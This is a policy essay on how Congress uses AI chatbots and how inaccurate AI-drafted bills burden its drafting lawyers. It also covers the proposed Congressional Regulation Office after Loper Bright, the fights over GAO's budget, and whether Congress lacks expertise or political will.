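Congress is already using AI to save staff time. The House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, and about half are in use, according to *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, a Washington Post report republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Staff use chatbots to sort mail, draft amendments and write questions for hearings. One 22-year-old press secretary said AI saves her three or four hours a week.

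Neither chamber has prepared its staff well to use AI. Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains legislative staff, told Tews (2026) in *Can Congress Use AI?* that the House and Senate approve different tools and provide little training, and that some staff have never written a prompt. Most staff who spoke to the Post did not know the rules, and nobody could name a case of either chamber disciplining someone for breaking them.

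AI can save an aide a few hours, but it does not replace an expert. CRS tested whether AI could do some of its analysts' work by having six models summarise about 1,000 bills over two years. Fewer than 3 per cent of the summaries met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026). Legis1 counts 3,000 summaries, or about three per bill.

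This result probably understates what current AI can do. Models improved a great deal during those two years, and a single figure for all six doesn't show any difference between the oldest and the newest. It also doesn't separate summaries that needed one correction from summaries that were useless. CRS plans to test five more AI products, including ChatGPT and Claude, in the budget year that began in October 2026. Meanwhile, it hopes to use AI for a simpler task, identifying the bills that are heading for a vote so that analysts can summarise those first.

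Some members' offices have not waited for CRS. The staff of Representative Keith Self, a Texas Republican, built a tool that summarises bills, recommends floor strategies and drafts a statement of a bill's regulatory effects. The chairman of the Committee on House Administration praised it for costing less than a dollar to run. The office still needs someone who can tell whether the statement of regulatory effects is right.

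When nobody does that checking earlier, the House counsel's office has to fix the mistakes. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* summarises a Politico investigation from August 2026. Someone who has advised the office said that its lawyers spend more time fixing AI-drafted bills than they would spend writing them from scratch. Even a small mistake can be serious. For example, a bill that defines "state" as the 50 states can exclude Washington, DC, and tribal nations from a federal programme. Other drafts cite the wrong statutes.

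"Swamping" may be too strong. Politico cited a 72 per cent rise in requests to the office, but that covered only the first 60 days of this Congress. Over the first 13 months, requests were 5.7 per cent higher than in the same period of the previous Congress. The complaint is about how long each draft takes, and the evidence for that comes from interviews, several of them anonymous. Still, Warren Burke, who heads the office, told Congress in March that he expected AI to add to the office's workload in the near term.

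The office had 78 attorneys in 2025, 59 per cent more than in the Congress that began in 2019, but their average experience had fallen by 22 per cent. If AI lets every congressional office produce bills quickly, Congress will need more people who can spot a bad definition, and it can't train them as quickly as AI can draft bills.

TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* describes how the House once wrote tax law. Members and staff settled the policy first, and an expert drafter questioned them closely about it before writing any text. The blog suggests that AI could help revive this process if staff used it to work through a policy in stages instead of asking it for a finished bill. For instance, a staffer could ask a model to list the groups a definition leaves out, then take the list to the drafting lawyers.

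AI bills present an extra problem because the chatbots Congress uses come from companies it is trying to regulate. A staffer who asks ChatGPT or Claude about the FRONTIER Act is consulting a product of OpenAI or Anthropic. The answer may be fair, and may even include objections that the company's lobbyists would leave out, but the staffer would need to know a good deal about AI to be sure.

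## The proposed Congressional Regulation Office and the budgets of support agencies

Drafting mistakes in AI bills have mattered more since 28 June 2024, when the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The decision ended a 40-year-old rule that judges should accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Kosar used the occasion to promote an idea he had been developing since 2016, a Congressional Regulation Office that would analyse federal regulations for Congress.

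### What Loper Bright changed

The old rule came from a 1984 case, *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, which Chafetz (2024), a Georgetown law professor, described in testimony to a House committee. A 1977 law required permits for new or modified "stationary sources" of air pollution but did not say whether a source was a single smokestack or a whole plant. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let states choose the whole plant, so a factory could replace equipment without a permit if its total emissions didn't rise. The Supreme Court upheld the EPA's policy. From then on, judges applied a law as written if it was clear, and otherwise accepted any reasonable reading by the agency.

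Under Loper Bright, judges must find the best reading of a statute themselves. They can still give weight to the agency's view, particularly if it has been consistent. They must also respect a law that explicitly gives the agency discretion, for instance by telling it to set "reasonable" limits.

Congress now has more reason to draft precisely. If it neither settles a detail itself nor states plainly that the agency will, a judge will probably decide. Suppose a law covers AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing, but doesn't say whether that includes the computing used to generate training data. Before 2024, a court would usually have accepted the regulator's answer if it was reasonable. A developer who dislikes the answer now has a better chance of getting a different one in court.

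Chafetz suggested that Congress's drafting lawyers could by default add a clause to every bill directing courts to uphold any reasonable agency reading of the law. He was not confident it would work. Five Supreme Court justices have said they want to revive limits on how much power Congress can delegate, and the court already requires explicit permission from Congress for any rule it considers "major", which could easily include some AI rules.

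### What the office would do

In his written statement for testimony on 23 July 2024, *The Demise of Chevron Deference Invites Congress to Revamp its Role*, Kosar called both the hopes and the fears about Loper Bright overstated, since agencies would continue to issue rules. He complained that Congress employs almost nobody to check those rules. In *Staffing Congress to Strengthen Oversight of the Administrative State* (2024), he counted more than 180,000 pages of federal regulations in force. Agencies complete between 40 and 170 rules a year that each affect the economy by $100 million or more. Yet of the 5,090 hearings that committees held from 2015 to 2018, only 103 were explicitly about regulation.

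The office would have two main jobs. It would make its own estimate of the costs and benefits of each significant rule an agency proposed, publish the estimate, send it to the responsible committee and file it as a public comment. It would also review how existing rules had worked, using data collected since they were adopted. Some of these reviews would cover whole areas, such as food safety, where several agencies regulate the same thing.

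Kosar did not tell the committee how large the office would be or what it would cost. In *The Case for a Congressional Regulation Office* (2016), Wallach and Kosar used the size of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) as a long-term target. CBO then had about 235 staff and a budget of $45 million a year. Senate appropriators proposed $74.8 million for CBO in fiscal 2026, so a new office of that size would now cost roughly $75 million a year.

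Neither CBO nor CRS has a legal duty to track regulations. GAO reports on major rules, but the Foundation for American Innovation points out that these reports cover whether an agency followed the required procedure, not whether the rule makes sense. A White House office reviews agencies' estimates, but it works for the president.

It is less clear that members would use the new office. Kosar told the committee that he answered thousands of requests in his decade at CRS and could not recall one asking him to explain a proposed rule. He was suggesting a way for members to make better use of CRS, but his experience also suggests that they have little interest in proposed rules, and lack of demand contributed to the closure of OTA.

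Kosar's design partly addresses this problem. An agency would have to respond to the office's public comment, so the analysis could change a rule even if no member of Congress read it. Wallach and Kosar also noted that CBO became important because Congress wrote it into the budget process. The REINS Act, a bill that would make Congress vote on major rules, might give the regulation office a similar role. Kosar said his office would be very useful if that bill passed.

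### The other witnesses

In the transcript of the Committee on House Administration's hearing *Congress in a Post-Chevron World* (2024), all five witnesses told the chairman that Congress was not set up to review agencies' rules, but they disagreed about what to do.

Chafetz doubted that one office could know enough about every subject. He wanted Congress to put specialists, including scientists, on its committees and give them access to databases and sometimes laboratories. Even then, he said, Congress could not replace the agencies' expertise.

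Kosar's doubt about a single office seems right for AI. Wallach and Kosar expected the office to review about 100 significant rules a year, which would leave at most just over two people for each rule. Few of those rules would concern AI, so the office would have little reason to keep many AI specialists.

But committee chairs decide what their committees work on, and Kosar found that fewer than 20 per cent of House committee staff with policy duties stay in their posts for more than five years. He does not object to adding committee staff as well.

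Crews (2024), of the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, wanted a similar office with a formal bias against regulation, to offset the pro-regulation bias he sees in the rest of the government. A formal bias would probably ruin the office. Wallach and Kosar attributed CBO's survival to the trust of both parties, and a Democratic majority would have good reason to close an office designed to oppose regulation.

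Crews also worried less about vague laws than about clear laws that exceed Congress's constitutional powers. On that view, expert help with an AI law could make things worse if it made excessive regulation more effective.

Paul Ray of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that Congress would never regain control by reacting to agencies, and he wanted it to pass the REINS Act. Satya Thallam, who had worked in the White House's regulatory review office, suggested a cheap trial inside GAO. Kosar was also open to a trial, but inside CBO.

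Joseph Morelle, the committee's senior Democrat, said he would triple Congress's budget if he could, but he compared the witnesses to homeowners who want a million dollars of improvements on a budget of $100,000. The House had voted down its own funding bill the week before. The $7 billion bill was about 0.4 per cent of the annual spending the House was proposing, and Morelle said it failed because members thought it too expensive.

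### How the office would handle an AI law

Several people at the hearing brought up AI, but Kosar did not, and he has not said how the office he proposes would handle it. His proposal can still apply to a law that leaves technical rules to a federal regulator, as the main frontier AI bills do.

The office could do only a little before such a law passed. Wallach and Kosar suggested that it might write reports explaining technical subjects, as OTA did. Its studies of old rules could also help with new laws. Before voting to license private AI auditors, for example, members could read how licensed inspectors had performed in other industries. But the House counsel's office and committee staff would still check a bill's definitions.

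Loper Bright is therefore an odd argument for Kosar's office. The decision makes careful drafting more valuable, but the office would mostly study the rules that agencies write after a law is drafted. The Bipartisan Policy Center's advice fits the decision better. According to Axios (2025), the center recommended more committee staff, and more money for drafting lawyers so that bills contain more specific definitions.

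The office would be more useful once the regulator proposed a rule. Suppose the regulator wants a safety test that would cost developers $60 million a year, and estimates that it would cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The expected benefit is 0.01 × $10 billion, or $100 million a year, so the rule looks worthwhile. The office could point out that the test has to cut the chance by at least 0.6 percentage points to cover its cost, and ask how the regulator knows the cut would be 1 point and not 0.5. The office wouldn't know either, but members would learn what the estimate depends on, and the regulator would have to reply.

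Congress would learn less from reviewing the rule later. If the yearly risk of an accident is 2 per cent, the chance of ten years without one is about 82 per cent. At 1 per cent, it is about 90 per cent, so a decade without an accident would be very weak evidence that the test had worked. The office could learn more from smaller, more frequent incidents, and it could check what the test had actually cost. The rule might also be out of date by then. Chafetz told the committee that most rules take years to write and that nobody knew what AI would be like in five or ten years.

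### The fight over GAO's budget

Congress has not created the Congressional Regulation Office, and since 2025 House Republicans have tried to cut the budget of its largest support agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Kosar described the first attempt in *Senate appropriators reject House cuts to congressional funding for Capitol Hill operations* (Washington Examiner, 2025). The House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28, on party lines, to cut GAO's budget by 49 per cent. It also wanted to stop GAO from suing when the executive branch refuses to spend money that Congress has approved. The Senate kept GAO's funding level and passed its bill 81 to 15.

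The Senate prevailed in the text released during the shutdown of late 2025, which kept GAO's budget intact and dropped the limit on lawsuits, according to Roll Call's *GAO, Library of Congress avoid cuts in Legislative Branch bill*. The House committee approved a smaller cut on 20 May 2026, again by 34 votes to 28. That bill would put GAO $200 million below its enacted budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Committee Advances $7.3 Billion Legislative Branch Bill* (2026).

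| GAO funding | House committee | Senate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 | $415.4 million | $811.9 million | $811.9 million |
| Fiscal 2027 | $611.9 million | $860 million (Republican draft) | Undecided |

The Senate's committee did not vote on any spending bills for 2027 because its members could not agree on the total. On 1 September the House cleared a temporary measure to fund the government until 11 December (Roll Call, *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat*, 2026). Senate Republicans published their draft on 12 November. The draft would raise GAO's budget by nearly 6 per cent and leave the agency's right to sue unchanged (Heller, *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*, 2026).

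Congress will probably put off the decision again. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, began the procedure for a package that would include another temporary measure (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Appropriations Committee, expects that measure to last until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). Democrats, who opposed the 2025 cut, take over the House in January, so the House's figure for 2027 is unlikely to survive.

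Even a level budget reduces what a support agency can do because, as Kosar points out, these agencies spend most of their money on staff, whose pay and healthcare cost more each year. GAO received $811.9 million in both 2025 and 2026. If its costs rise by 3 per cent a year, it would need about $861 million in 2027 to do what it did in 2025, so the Senate's increase would only restore its 2025 capacity.

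The House bill of 2025 would have cut GAO's budget, but it was not a general attack on expertise, since it would have given CRS and CBO small increases and the House's own committees and offices 5.3 per cent more. Republicans probably singled out GAO because it had found that the Trump administration illegally withheld money. The cut could have affected GAO's technology team, even though the dispute had nothing to do with technology. A Congressional Regulation Office would run the same risk, since its job would be to contradict the president's agencies.

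### Expertise or political will

Kosar's explanation is that Congress has the power and money to hire experts but lacks the will, partly because voters think it already has too many staff. Some Republicans who want more staff also see voters' views as an obstacle. Representative Barry Loudermilk of Georgia acknowledged in Roll Call's *More congressional staff?* (2024) that adding staff can be hard to justify to people who earn far less than congressional aides.

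Fear of voters explains why Congress underfunds itself, but not why it fails to act on what it already knows. Wallach and Kosar's own main example shows this second failure. In 2007 Congress ordered fuel companies to use rising amounts of biofuel made from plant waste, reaching 500 million gallons in 2012. Almost none existed that year. The EPA lowered the requirement to about 10 million gallons, and refiners had to buy waivers for fuel they could not get. The refiners won in court in 2013, but the EPA kept the same method for setting later targets and Congress did not fix the law.

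Wallach and Kosar blame this partly on Congress's inability to understand the effects of its policies, but Congress didn't need a cost-benefit analysis to see that the fuel did not exist. They also offer a better explanation. Members find the arrangement "quite comfortable" because agencies make the hard decisions and members can complain about them on behalf of their constituents.

The dispute over state AI laws is similar. In *Congress needs an AI framework now*, Knapp (2026) warned in August that disagreement over whether federal law should override them could prevent a bill that otherwise had support from both parties from passing. More than 250 state lawmakers had opposed overriding state laws, while the White House and some of its allies in Congress were still looking for ways to block them. Knapp works for the Alliance for Secure AI, which lobbies for AI safety laws, so he has an interest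 in setting the issue aside. Experts could tell members which state laws conflict and what it costs a company to comply with all of them, but not whether California should be allowed to regulate AI companies more strictly than Congress does.

The three main frontier AI bills avoid that dispute because they would not override stronger state laws, but none of them has passed either. Committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but by September party leaders, who control the House schedule, had not brought any of them to the floor.

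Wallach and Kosar reply that members who cannot tell good criticism of an agency from bad fall back on "blind trust and blind anger", so ignorance may make Congress more partisan. This is plausible for a member who wants to act on AI but does not know what to do. But CBO has advised Congress on the federal budget for about 50 years, so if expert advice did much to reduce party conflict, the budget should be one of the places where that shows.

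In January, Kosar (2026) complained in *What's Wrong with Congress?* that Congress had passed only six of its twelve spending bills, almost four months into the fiscal year and after a 43-day shutdown. He and Wallach think CBO has made budget debates more substantive, and they are probably right. Experts on AI could similarly improve the laws Congress passes without making it more likely to pass them.
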